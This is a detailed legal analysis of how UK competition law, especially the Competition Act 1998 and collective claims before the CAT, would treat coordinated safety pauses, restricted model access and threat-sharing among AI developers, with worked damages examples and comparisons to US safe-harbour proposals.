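Under the *Competition Act 1998*, the CAT must presume that a cartel causes loss or damage unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption can apply even if no regulator has found a cartel, but the claimant must prove that the agreement was one.

The Act defines a cartel as an agreement or concerted practice between competitors that is "aimed at" coordinating their competitive behaviour or otherwise influencing competition. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes fixing prices, allocating production quotas and sharing customers.

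A common timetable for releasing AI models would probably meet this definition because it coordinates when rivals compete for customers. A limit on the number or size of new models resembles a production quota. An exchange of jailbreak reports would probably not meet the definition, unless the companies also used the exchange to coordinate their launches.

A pause that follows a failed safety test is harder to classify. Developers would say they aimed to prevent an accident, not to influence competition. The claimant would reply that the developers planned to prevent it by coordinating their releases, and the definition has no exception for good motives. Developers could also point out that the EU directive behind these rules justified the presumption partly by the secrecy of cartels. This is a reasonable argument for excluding a published pact, but the UK definition does not mention secrecy.

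Even if the presumption applied, it would not establish how much subscribers had lost or which of them had lost it. The developers could also rebut it, for example by proving that no member of the pact had a new model ready. The presumption would therefore be most useful against a defence that subscribers had lost nothing.

### Estimating a total for the class

Judges might estimate the loss roughly, which lawyers call the "broad axe" approach, using a survey that asks subscribers to choose between plans with different models and prices. They could also compare the prices of plans with older and newer models, or look at what users of a similar service outside the agreement received. Each method has weaknesses. For example, people may exaggerate in a survey how much a better model is worth to them, and a more expensive plan usually includes other benefits besides a newer model.

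Section 47C of the Act allows aggregate damages to be awarded without calculating each class member's loss, but the class representative still has to justify the total. If there is no evidence of harm, an expert cannot make up for that by guessing the loss per subscriber and multiplying it by the number of subscribers in the class.

### Which companies would have to pay

If a pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caused a £30 million loss, the class representative could sue OpenAI alone for all of it, because liability is normally joint and several. OpenAI could then ask a court to make the others contribute according to their responsibility. A developer with few UK customers might therefore face a claim far larger than its own UK sales.

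The Act makes an exception for some small companies. A small or medium-sized business with less than 5% of the market owes damages only to its own direct and indirect customers if full liability would destroy it financially. The exception does not cover a company that led the breach, coerced others into joining or had broken competition law before. The exception might protect a start-up that signed a pact, but not the large developers.

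The risk of a claim could last for years after a pause ended. In England and Wales, claimants have six years to sue, starting only when the breach has stopped and the claimant knows, or should know, enough to bring a claim. The six years do not run during a CMA investigation or for a year after it ends, so even an investigation closed without a decision would extend the deadline.

### A worked example

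The figures in this example are invented. Five million UK subscribers each pay £20 a month during a six-month slowdown, so together they spend £600 million. The table shows the damages if the slowdown made the service worth 1%, 5% or 10% less than they paid. It then shows the damages in each case if half the delay would have happened anyway.

| Loss of value | Pact caused the whole delay | Loss per subscriber | Half the delay would have happened anyway | Loss per subscriber |
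|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £6 million | £1.20 | £3 million | 60p |
| 5% | £30 million | £6 | £15 million | £3 |
| 10% | £60 million | £12 | £30 million | £6 |

The calculation assumes that each month of delay costs subscribers the same amount. The first month after a major launch might be worth more to them than the sixth, particularly if a competitor outside the pact soon offered something similar.

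These are also averages. A £30 million loss could mean that every subscriber lost £6, or that one million lost £30 and the rest lost nothing. The CAT could award the same total as aggregate damages in either case, but it would still need a sensible way to distribute the money.

The class representative's own budget might be £20 million or more, over three times the damages at a 1% loss of value. At 5%, the damages would exceed the budget only if the pact had caused most of the delay. At 10%, a funder that received 34% of the full £60 million, the same share Innsworth received in *Merricks*, would get £20.4 million. That is about what it would have invested, although the class might also recover some of its legal costs from the developers.

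Interest would increase the total, but not enough to change the result. At 8% simple interest, the rate in Rachael Kent's case against Apple, £30 million would grow to £42 million in five years.

A claim of this size could still produce a settlement. Stagecoach paid £25 million to settle its part of the train-fare litigation, according to a judgment published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024). But an AI developer would have less reason to pay that much if its experts could show that most of the delay would have happened anyway.

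These subscribers' losses would have to equal 83% of what they paid over the six months to reach the £500 million that funders reportedly look for. If they lost 5%, the slowdown would have to last more than eight years to reach that sum.

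## Claims by excluded rivals and business customers

One business can lose more from an anticompetitive restriction than millions of subscribers. In July 2026 a software reseller defeated Microsoft's attempt to block its £140 million claim over alleged restrictions on the secondary software market, according to Law360's *Microsoft Can't Stop £140M Copyright Claim Over CAT Remit*. The claim is for more than twice what five million AI subscribers would lose if a six-month slowdown made a £20 subscription 10% less valuable. A company suing for its own losses also doesn't need certification or a class representative.

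| Claimant | Likely harm | Hardest point to prove | Natural form of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer outside a pact | Lost sales, if members refuse to deal with it | That the refusal cost it customers | Individual |
| Open-weight developer that cannot meet a joint standard | Lost contracts with customers who insist on the standard | That those customers would have chosen its model | Individual |
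| Firm refused a restricted model or shared threat information | Lost customers or higher security costs | What it would have achieved with access | Individual |
| Small business that builds on the signatories' models | Higher prices or a weaker model | An overcharge common to the class | Opt-out |
| Large business that builds on those models | Lost profit from delayed products | Its own launch plans and likely sales | Individual or opt-in |

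### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement to slow development usually helps, by itself, a developer that stays out of it, because customers who want a better model can switch to that developer. The outside developer has a claim only if the members also make it harder for outsiders to compete. For example, members that rent out computing power might agree to supply only developers that have signed.

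UK competition law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to cut off another company. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that was taking business from them. They argued that Akcenta was trading illegally. The Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities. It treated the agreement as a restriction by object. AI developers that jointly cut off a company they suspected of copying their models would face the same objection, even if they were right about the copying.

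A joint standard excludes rivals less directly. Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download and run them. These developers cannot recall a model after release or switch off other people's copies, so they would fail any standard that required either. Failing it would cost them money only if customers, insurers or cloud platforms insisted on the standard.

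The CAT dealt with a similar problem in *Socrates Training v Law Society* (2017). The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, ran an accreditation scheme for firms that handle house purchases. The scheme required firms to buy training on money laundering and mortgage fraud from the Law Society. Socrates, a small company that sold competing training, sued. The CAT found that the Law Society had breached both the Chapter I prohibition and the ban on abuse of dominance, but only from when mortgage lenders had made accreditation a "must have" for many firms. An open-weight developer would likewise need evidence that buyers had started to treat the AI standard as compulsory.

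Socrates complained about who could provide the training, whereas an open-weight developer would have to challenge the content of the standard. That is harder if the ability to withdraw a dangerous model is a real safety benefit. The developer would have a stronger case if the standard applied to small models that posed little danger, or if the signatories had ignored another way to control the same risk.

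In *Courage v Crehan* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a party to an unlawful agreement can claim damages unless it bears significant responsibility for the breach. A start-up might therefore be able to sue over a safety pact it signed if it had to accept the large developers' terms to keep its access to their models.

### Proving lost profits and lost chances

An excluded rival has to show what it would have earned without the restriction. A young company has few past sales to rely on, so its business plan may be the main evidence, and the defendants will argue that the plan was too optimistic. Achilles, which had an established business, recovered less than a third of what it claimed from Network Rail.

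A small bus company did much worse in *2 Travel v Cardiff City Transport* (2012). Cardiff's main operator had run extra buses at a loss to drive 2 Travel off its routes, and the Office of Fair Trading had already found this to be an abuse. The CAT awarded about £34,000 for lost profits and £60,000 in exemplary damages, but rejected 2 Travel's other claims for compensation, including one for a lost commercial opportunity.

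English law sets two standards for a loss that depends on hypothetical events. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what it would have done itself. It then need only show a real chance that other people would have acted as it hoped, and the court reduces the damages to reflect that chance.

Suppose a company that makes software for lawyers says that a pact delayed the model it needed for a new product. It must first prove that it would probably have launched the product. If the launch would have given it a 40% chance of winning a contract worth £2 million in profit, the lost chance was worth £800,000. But if the customer signed the same contract with the company six months later, the company lost only the benefit of having it earlier.

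### Business customers as a class

Recent claims against Google, Apple and Rightmove are the best guide to how the CAT would treat a class of companies that build on AI models. All the claims allege abuse of dominance.

#### Search advertisers against Google

On 5 August 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal certified an opt-out claim by about 880,000 advertisers, who say Google's conduct made search advertising more expensive (*Or Brook Class Representative Limited v Alphabet Inc*). Their economist puts the damages at around £5 billion. Google had argued that the claim should be opt-in, because a small percentage of advertisers accounted for most of the claim's value.

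The tribunal disagreed. It thought recruiting members could take more than a year, because businesses would ask about their liability for costs and whether they would have to disclose documents. It expected that many would not join, particularly those with claims in the tens of thousands of pounds. It also accepted as common sense that companies might not want a dispute with a key commercial partner, although it would have reached the same decision without this point.

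Google also pointed out that less than 1% of the damages had reached passengers in the only opt-out case to get to the distribution stage. The tribunal expected the advertisers to receive a far larger share, because Google could identify many of them and refund them through their accounts. A class of AI business customers would have the same advantage, since developers bill them for what they use.

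However, the advertisers' claim rests largely on a 2018 European Commission decision. Their representative also spent more than £6.4 million before disclosure began, which the tribunal called "extremely high". Claimants challenging an AI safety agreement that no regulator had condemned would have to do more to prove liability.

#### App developers against Apple and Google

Apple made the first attempt to have a collective claim decertified, according to Macfarlanes' *Apple fails in bid to decertify collective proceedings*. It argued that the Supreme Court's *Evans* ruling had undermined the CAT's earlier decision to let app developers claim on an opt-out basis over Apple's commission.

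The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Sean Ennis v Apple Inc* (2026) explains why Apple failed. A few developers had claims large enough to pursue alone, but up to 98.5% of the class had claims worth less than £100,000. When the tribunal asked where it should divide the class, Apple's barrister declined to suggest a figure. Class members also had substantially the same contract with Apple and paid under the same system.

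The tribunal also treated public concern about retaliation as favouring an opt-out claim. It did not find that Apple would retaliate, but thought the concern could affect how reasonable developers behaved. Scott+Scott, which acts for the developers, reports in *CAT sets Guardrails for Apple’s Communications with Class* that the tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal and that Apple has made a further application.

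In a similar case, the CAT approved Google's £260 million settlement with UK app developers in September 2026, a record according to Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*. The class had about 2,200 members, for an average of roughly £118,000 each before any deductions for lawyers and funders. By comparison, Mastercard's £200 million settlement covered 44 million shoppers.

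#### Estate agents against Rightmove

Jeremy Newman, a former member of the CMA's panel, wants to sue Rightmove for charging estate agents excessive fees. He has no regulator's finding to rely on. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Notice of a Claim under Section 47B of the Competition Act 1998* (2026) values the claim at about £1.6 billion for 7,200 businesses, most of them small. The average of £222,000 per business makes opt-in proceedings look more practical than they would be for consumers, although large chains may account for much of the total.

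Before the certification hearing on 2 and 3 November, Newman said that few small businesses, if any, could justify the time, cost and risk of suing alone or opting in. Rightmove says the claim has no merit and expects to spend £2.3 million on legal costs (Loc, 2026, *Tribunal hears £1.5bn group claim against Rightmove*). In July, Newman's lawyers had told the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) that a "significant number" of agents feared commercial consequences if they gave evidence (Loc, 2026, *Estate agents fear retaliation in Rightmove legal dispute*). The CAT had not given judgment by late November. Its decision will be useful to anyone planning a standalone claim for small AI businesses.

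#### A class of companies that build on AI

Fifty thousand UK businesses that lost £10,000 each would have a claim worth £500 million, the size that reportedly attracts funders. The class representative would do best to claim an overcharge, such as a higher price for each unit of text that a model processes, because an economist could apply one method to everyone's bills. Lost profits vary too much for that, since a delay might cause one customer to miss a product launch and hardly affect another.

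A company with large lost profits would do better to opt out and sue on its own, because it might receive only its share of the overcharge if it stayed in the class.

Developers could also argue that business customers had passed the overcharge on to their own customers. If consumers were claiming for the same overcharge, the two classes would be on opposite sides over whether it had been passed on. The tribunal identified this conflict between Google's advertisers and a separate consumer class, although it expects them to share lawyers and experts on almost everything else.

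### What changes when the target is an agreement

A claimant who alleges abuse of dominance must define a market and prove that the defendant dominates it. That would be difficult against any one AI developer while several companies offer comparable models. Under the Chapter I prohibition, the claimant can sue companies that are not dominant but must prove that they coordinated.

The same contracts can support a claim of abuse of dominance or a claim that the agreement itself is unlawful. Google's advertisers plead its agreements with Apple and phone makers as part of Google's alleged abuse. A claimant suing over an AI safety agreement would probably focus on the agreement instead.

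This choice has three further consequences. First, developers could rely on the section 9 exemption, which does not apply to abuse of dominance. Second, if the pact met the statutory definition of a cartel, a claimant could use the presumption that cartels cause harm. Third, a business that depends on Anthropic could sue OpenAI alone, which might reduce its fear of retaliation, although OpenAI could still bring Anthropic into the case.

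Business customers harmed by an agreement do not always need an opt-out claim. In the truck cartel litigation, 11,000 claimants opted in, and the CAT chose their claim over an opt-out alternative. Tesco and Asda are bringing their own claims against salmon producers over an alleged cartel. When the CAT refused to certify a consumer claim against the same producers, it noted that the supermarkets would have to prove the cartel anyway and called the consumer representative's costs "inexplicably high". If a large AI customer sued first, subscribers might have to show why they needed an expensive case of their own.

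### Apple's app-tracking rules as a protective measure

In September 2026 app developers filed a £2 billion opt-out claim over App Tracking Transparency, a privacy feature that Apple introduced in April 2021. This claim is the closest UK parallel to a challenge by companies that an AI safety standard excludes, because Apple defends the feature as protection for users.

Hausfeld's *Apple Faces £2 Billion Legal Action* (2026) sets out the claimants' case. Data protection law already requires developers to get users' consent before tracking them for advertising. Apple makes developers ask again, in a prompt it designed, but does not put its own services through the same process. The claimants say this cost them advertising income and gave Apple's advertising business an advantage. Apple replies that the feature gives users a simple choice and applies equally to all developers, including itself,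 according to Entrepreneur India's *Apple Faces USD 2.7 Bn Lawsuit in UK Over App Privacy Feature*.

The claimants accept that privacy deserves protection. Their representative is a company directed by Ann Pope, the CMA's former senior director for antitrust, who says privacy rules should apply fairly. Apple therefore cannot win just by proving tracking is harmful. AI developers would have the same difficulty if they required outsiders to pass an independent safety test but assessed their own models internally, because evidence that the models were dangerous would not explain the difference in treatment.

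Authorities in France and Italy have fined Apple over the feature, and in August 2026 Apple agreed to change the prompts after a German investigation. These findings cannot prove the UK case at trial, but the documents behind them might help. The CAT has not yet decided whether to certify the claim. Because Apple imposed its rules alone, the case will not settle how the law treats a standard that rivals write together.

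### Project Glasswing and restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a public release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. They could use the model only to find and fix security flaws.

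Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the programme could break American antitrust law. She objects that members can secure their products before their competitors can, so Google's browser might be safer than a smaller company's when similar models become widely available. She also objects that members exchange technical information in private, which could help them align their behaviour in other ways. Singh notes that smaller security firms were left out and that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure.

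The security case for restricting access is strong. Attackers can use the same tool as defenders to find flaws, and each additional user increases the risk of a leak. Giving access first to the makers of operating systems and browsers also protects the many people and businesses that use their products, including the excluded firms. Singh accepts that the risks are undeniable, but notes that the harm OpenAI feared when it held back an earlier model, GPT-2, did not occur.

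In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. The jump in exploitation supports restricting access to Mythos, while the unclear gain in finding flaws makes it harder for an excluded security firm to prove that it lost customers because it could not use the model for that purpose.

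Singh says the consortium is clearly concerted action. Under UK law, Anthropic's contract with each member is an agreement, but that does not prove that the members agreed to exclude anyone. If Anthropic alone decided whom to admit, an excluded firm would probably have to show that Anthropic was dominant and then meet the strict test in *Bronner* (1998). In that case, the Court of Justice required that access be indispensable and that refusal be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm seeking access. The excluded firm would have a considerably stronger claim if existing members could veto applicants, or if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to refuse the same companies.

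The restriction also lasted only two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Such a short period would limit most damages claims, although a security firm might still have lost a contract to CrowdStrike in that time.

Threat information raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. A developer that could not see the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak reports would have to prove that it would have acted on a particular report in time to prevent an attack. It would probably want access to future reports more than damages.

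### Injunctions and the fast track

A developer that pays damages for the harm a safety measure caused can keep the measure, whereas an injunction can end it. The CAT grants a final injunction after the claimant has proved a breach, but it can also grant an interim injunction that lasts until trial, before it has fully tested the safety evidence.

The CAT decides whether to grant an interim order on the same principles as the High Court, which come from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). It asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more if the interim decision turned out to be wrong. A start-up that would go out of business before trial has a much stronger case for an interim order than a subscriber whose access to a better chatbot is delayed.

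In *Dahabshiil v Barclays* (2013), Barclays wanted to close the account of a company that transferred money to Somalia, because of the risk that criminals or terrorists would misuse the service. The company alleged abuse of dominance, and the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until trial. A business cut off from an AI model could ask for a similar order.

If AI developers could identify a specific danger, they would have a stronger argument against an interim order than Barclays had. Barclays could still monitor the account and close it later, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, and damages could not put right a serious attack. These points should weigh heavily against an order to release a dangerous model, but less heavily against an order to restore one customer's access under supervision.

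The CAT would more likely stop developers from following a joint timetable than order any of them to release a model. Each developer could then decide for itself whether to keep waiting. The effect might be small if they all had good reasons to pause, but a pact that worked only because each company trusted the others to wait could collapse within days.

A claimant who obtains an interim injunction normally has to promise to compensate the defendants if the injunction later proves unjustified. Compensating an AI developer for delaying or changing a major launch could ruin a small company. A class representative who seeks an interim injunction must show that they could pay any compensation due. Newman avoided this problem by not seeking an interim injunction against Rightmove.

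The fast-track procedure makes this easier for smaller claimants. Under the CAT's 2015 rules, the main hearing must start within six months of the order that puts a case on the fast track, and the tribunal caps the costs the winner can recover. It can also limit or waive the claimant's promise to pay compensation. The procedure is for individual claims, not collective proceedings, and suits cases that need a hearing of three days or less.

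Socrates used the fast track against the Law Society and reached trial in about seven months. An AI testing company could probably use it to challenge a narrow rule that excluded particular companies, such as one that recognised only one auditor. A claim that the largest developers had slowed the whole industry would involve too many documents and experts for the fast track, so the claimant would have to ask the tribunal to bring forward an ordinary trial.

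## Ways to reduce the exposure, and the reforms proposed

Developers can reduce the risk of a claim by changing the terms of a joint safety measure, but most changes that help in court also make the measure narrower, slower or easier to abandon. A government can exclude an agreement from competition law altogether. UK ministers are considering reforms that would make some collective claims harder to certify and others easier to fund.

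### What developers can change

If a developer acts alone, a claimant has no agreement to prove. Acting alone sacrifices little safety if the measure works whatever rivals do, such as admitting outside evaluators or publishing test results. It sacrifices far more if the danger comes from the industry as a whole. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, gives the example of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, which called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

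Developers who hire an independent evaluator still have an agreement with each other, but it is easier to defend, because an outsider applying objective tests has no commercial reason to prolong a pause. The legal risk is lowest when the evaluator reports only to the company it tested, but then other developers may not learn that their own models have the same fault. As a compromise, the evaluator could describe the fault to everyone without naming the company or revealing its launch plans. Each developer could then decide for itself how to respond, though some would probably carry on as before.

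A pause that covers only defined hazards and ends on a fixed date is harder to condemn as a restriction by object, and it also reduces the damages. In the earlier example, five million subscribers each pay £20 a month for a service that a slowdown makes 5% less valuable. They lose £30 million over six months but only £5 million over one month, which is far less than a collective claim costs to bring. But the list of hazards may omit an important one, and the pause may end before engineers have repaired the fault. Developers could renew the pause, but only if new test results justified it.

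Opening a measure to all developers on equal terms mainly guards against claims by excluded rivals. Under the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), a standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. However, a voluntary standard cannot force a careless developer to improve. A group that shares working jailbreaks also cannot admit everyone, since some applicants might leak them. It could publish its security requirements, apply them to founders as well as newcomers, and let an outsider hear appeals from rejected applicants.

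Opening a coordinated slowdown to more developers can increase the legal risk. Each developer that joins leaves customers with one fewer alternative, which makes it harder to show that enough competition remains for the section 9 exemption.

Keeping commercial information out of safety discussions makes it harder for a claimant to prove a concerted practice over releases. Engineers with no role in product planning could exchange reports on a standard form that describes the fault, the test and the repair, but leaves out launch dates, prices and computing budgets. Without launch dates, other developers may not know how soon a dangerous capability will reach the public. A developer could give its launch date to a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could then decide whom to warn.

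Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that a long review by company lawyers can also deter busy researchers, particularly at start-ups, from asking to cooperate at all. Rules agreed in advance on what engineers may share would avoid a fresh review of every report.

Developers should also collect their evidence for the section 9 exemption before they sign, because Network Rail lost in *Achilles* partly for lack of such records. The file should contain:

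- the test results that reveal the danger, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test;
- the milder measures that the developers considered, and why each would have failed;
- evidence that a company could not have paused alone for long enough;
- the products that the pause would delay, and the date of the next review.

Each developer should keep a dated copy of its own release plans and not show it to the others. The plans would help the CAT distinguish delay that the pact caused from delay that would have happened anyway. In an emergency, preparing all the records could take longer than is safe, so developers might agree a framework in advance and add the test results when a pause begins. The records could also help a claimant, who would quote at trial any engineer's note saying that a simple filter would fix the problem.

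### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

A company that breaks a pause while its rivals keep to it could win their customers. An effective pact therefore needs firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, a way to verify compliance and consequences for breaking the terms. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A claimant who obtained the signed document would hardly need to rely on executives' posts or private conversations.

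This conflict affects only one step of a UK claim. A vague understanding would be harder to prove than a signed pact, but much harder to defend once proved, because the developers would have no defined trigger to show that the restriction was necessary and no end date to show that it went no further than it had to. If they had also kept it secret, it would resemble an ordinary cartel. Developers that can achieve the same safety benefit separately should do so, but those that need to coordinate are probably better off with precise, published terms.

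Some features of a credible pause need not add much legal risk. An evaluator can confirm that each company is complying without passing its release plans to the others. Publicly naming a developer that broke the pact would be a much safer penalty than jointly refusing to supply it, which could itself be a restriction of competition by object.

### Legal protection from governments

A claimant can win damages only if there was a breach of the law, so the most useful question about any form of legal protection is whether it removes the breach or only makes a fine less likely. The American measures in the table affect only claims under American law.

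| Protection | Private damages claims | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty under UK legislation | Barred, as far as the duty requires the agreement | Barred to the same extent |
| UK public policy exclusion order | Barred for the agreements it covers | Barred to the same extent |
| CMA guidance | Still possible | Fines less likely |
| US National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limited to actual loss | Still possible |
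| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015 | Barred for qualifying exchanges | Barred for qualifying exchanges |
| US Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (proposed) | Barred if developers prove a defence | Injunctions still possible |

#### A legal duty to pause

Under Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998*, the Chapter I prohibition does not apply to an agreement to the extent that companies make it to comply with a legal requirement. If a UK statute required every developer to withhold a model that failed a specified test, the developers might not need an agreement, and subscribers could not recover damages under competition law for the resulting delay.

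The protection would cover only what the statute required, so a law that merely permitted companies to coordinate would not be enough. If the statute required a one-month pause and the developers agreed to three months, the other two months would still be open to challenge.

A duty also has a safety advantage because it can bind companies that would refuse to sign a pact. But Parliament would need time to pass it, and a threshold written into law might soon be outdated. If no other country imposed one, UK customers might have to wait for a model that customers elsewhere were already using.

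#### A public policy exclusion order

Ministers could act faster through another part of Schedule 3, which lets the Secretary of State make an order excluding an agreement, or a category of agreements, from the Chapter I prohibition if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can treat the prohibition as never having applied. It would end damages claims as well as fines, and neither the CMA nor the CAT would have to decide whether the agreement met the section 9 conditions.

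Ministers have used this power for emergencies. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* covered an agreement between the government and the petroleum industry on supplying fuel in a crisis. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers made orders covering groceries, dairy produce, health services and ferries to the Isle of Wight.

The second groceries order is the best model for AI. Ministers made it on 17 December 2020, when they feared that the pandemic and the end of the Brexit transition would disrupt food supplies. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2020) that the order aimed to let businesses coordinate "without fear of legal action". The government held no formal consultation. The order took effect on 11 January 2021 but protected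 agreements made since the day ministers signed it.

*The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* listed nine permitted activities. Some restricted what customers could buy, such as supermarkets jointly limiting purchases, reducing their ranges and temporarily closing stores. The companies could not exchange information about costs or prices. They had to send the Secretary of State a description of each agreement within 14 days, and the Secretary of State had to publish a register. The order expired on 31 March 2021.

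An AI order could follow the same pattern. It might allow developers to exchange reports of dangerous faults, pause a model that failed a named test, and delay a launch while the AI Security Institute examined the model. A public register would let customers see what the developers had agreed. Developers could still face claims for anything they did beyond the listed activities.

One safeguard for grocers would be difficult to copy in an AI order. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy stressed that grocers still could not collude on future business planning, but a coordinated slowdown is an agreement about future business plans. An AI order would therefore have to permit some narrowly defined discussion of releases. The department also recognised that large retailers might gain an advantage over small ones that did not take part, and small AI companies would have the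 same worry.

Ministers would also have to justify the order, and evidence of a specific and imminent danger would support it much better than general concern about the pace of AI. Excluded rivals or subscribers could ask the High Court to review the decision, and would probably do so if ministers backdated an order to defeat a claim that had already started. An order that covered only the Chapter I prohibition would not prevent a claim for abuse of dominance.

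Schedule 3 contains a further power to exclude agreements where competition law would conflict with the UK's international obligations. This could apply if the UK signed a binding treaty that required AI developers to pause. The Paris Call would probably not qualify, because it is not legally binding.

CMA guidance would be by far the easiest measure to introduce, but it would leave developers open to private claims, as the CMA's promise on environmental agreements does. For non-emergency measures, such as common testing standards, a block exemption might suit developers better. The CMA would have to recommend it and ministers would have to make it law, but it would then bind the CAT. A block exemption can cover only agreements likely to meet the section 9 conditions, so it would be hard to obtain for a broad slowdown.

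### American safe harbours

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must weigh a qualifying project's benefits instead of condemning it automatically, and companies that lose pay only the plaintiff's actual loss, not three times as much. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that joint testing might qualify, but most pauses would not, because the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The paper suggests that Congress extend the Act to output restrictions with a proven link to a specific safety risk, subject to a time limit and review.

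Copying the limit on damages would achieve nothing in the UK, because the CAT already awards only compensation in collective proceedings. The rule on weighing benefits would be more useful. A UK equivalent might require the CAT to examine the effects of a registered safety agreement before finding a breach, so that a claimant could not avoid that examination by classing the agreement as a restriction of competition "by object".

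The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015 gives stronger protection but covers less. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging qualifying information about cyber threats. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a policy statement that antitrust law should not obstruct such exchanges. The statement could not stop private lawsuits, so Congress passed the Act 20 months later. Felstead thinks the Act might already cover some research exchanges between AI developers, but he recommends an express exemption.

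In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a similar law for AI, with support from both parties in the House of Representatives. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect joint work on risks such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI. It would also cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing a model. Just Security's article on the bill was written by supporters who advised its sponsors.

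Developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing one of the listed risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could still seek an injunction. The "exclusive purpose" test could be hard to pass, because a plaintiff would quote Dario Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage to argue that the companies had a second motive.

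In September, senators also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Even if Congress passes an exemption, UK subscribers will still be able to sue under UK law. A notice to the Justice Department might even help them, because it would be a dated description of the agreement, written by the companies that made it.

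### The dispute over special protection

Developers argue that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation attacks and had not discussed how to counter them. Just Security reports that employees of some developers privately call their companies' lawyers a central reason for the lack of cooperation, but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

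Felstead argues that a company's chief lawyer will worry about years of litigation even if the company would eventually win. American law is particularly worrying because the US Supreme Court, in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), rejected the argument that competitive bidding was too dangerous for engineering. UK developers can at least cite safety benefits under the section 9 exemption.

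Opponents fear that safety would become a cover for collusion. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

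Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out an exemption but does not oppose AI legislation. In September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Mandatory rules would avoid much of the risk of collusion because the companies would not be setting their own limits.

Clearer guidance from the authorities would be a middle position. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether such guidance is needed or whether existing antitrust law can already identify genuine safety cooperation.

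The case for protection is strongest for exchanges of threat information, which do customers little harm and which lawyers seem to have restricted. It is weaker for a slowdown, because that is where companies have most to gain from collusion, and because Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Even Felstead opposes a general exemption. If the UK protected a pause, customers would lose their right to compensation for it, so the protection would need an expiry date, a public register and independent checks.

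### The July 2026 consultation

On 17 July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade published its proposals for reforming opt-out claims. It decided against limiting such claims to follow-on cases, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026). That limit would have ended the risk of an opt-out claim over any safety agreement that the CMA had not found unlawful.

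#### A stricter certification test

Under *Merricks*, the CAT asks whether collective proceedings would suit the claims better than individual ones. The proposed "absolute" test would require it to decide whether the case justified opt-out proceedings at all. The CAT would consider the claim's prospects, give more weight to costs and benefits, and check whether there was enough evidence to assess aggregate damages.

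The change would make small claims by AI subscribers much harder to certify. At present, a class representative with a doubtful case can stress that nobody would opt in to recover £10. BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) explains that the new test would let defendants challenge the merits of consumer claims that could not realistically proceed as opt-in claims. An expert would also have to show early on how to value the delayed model, to meet the requirement for evidence on aggregate damages.

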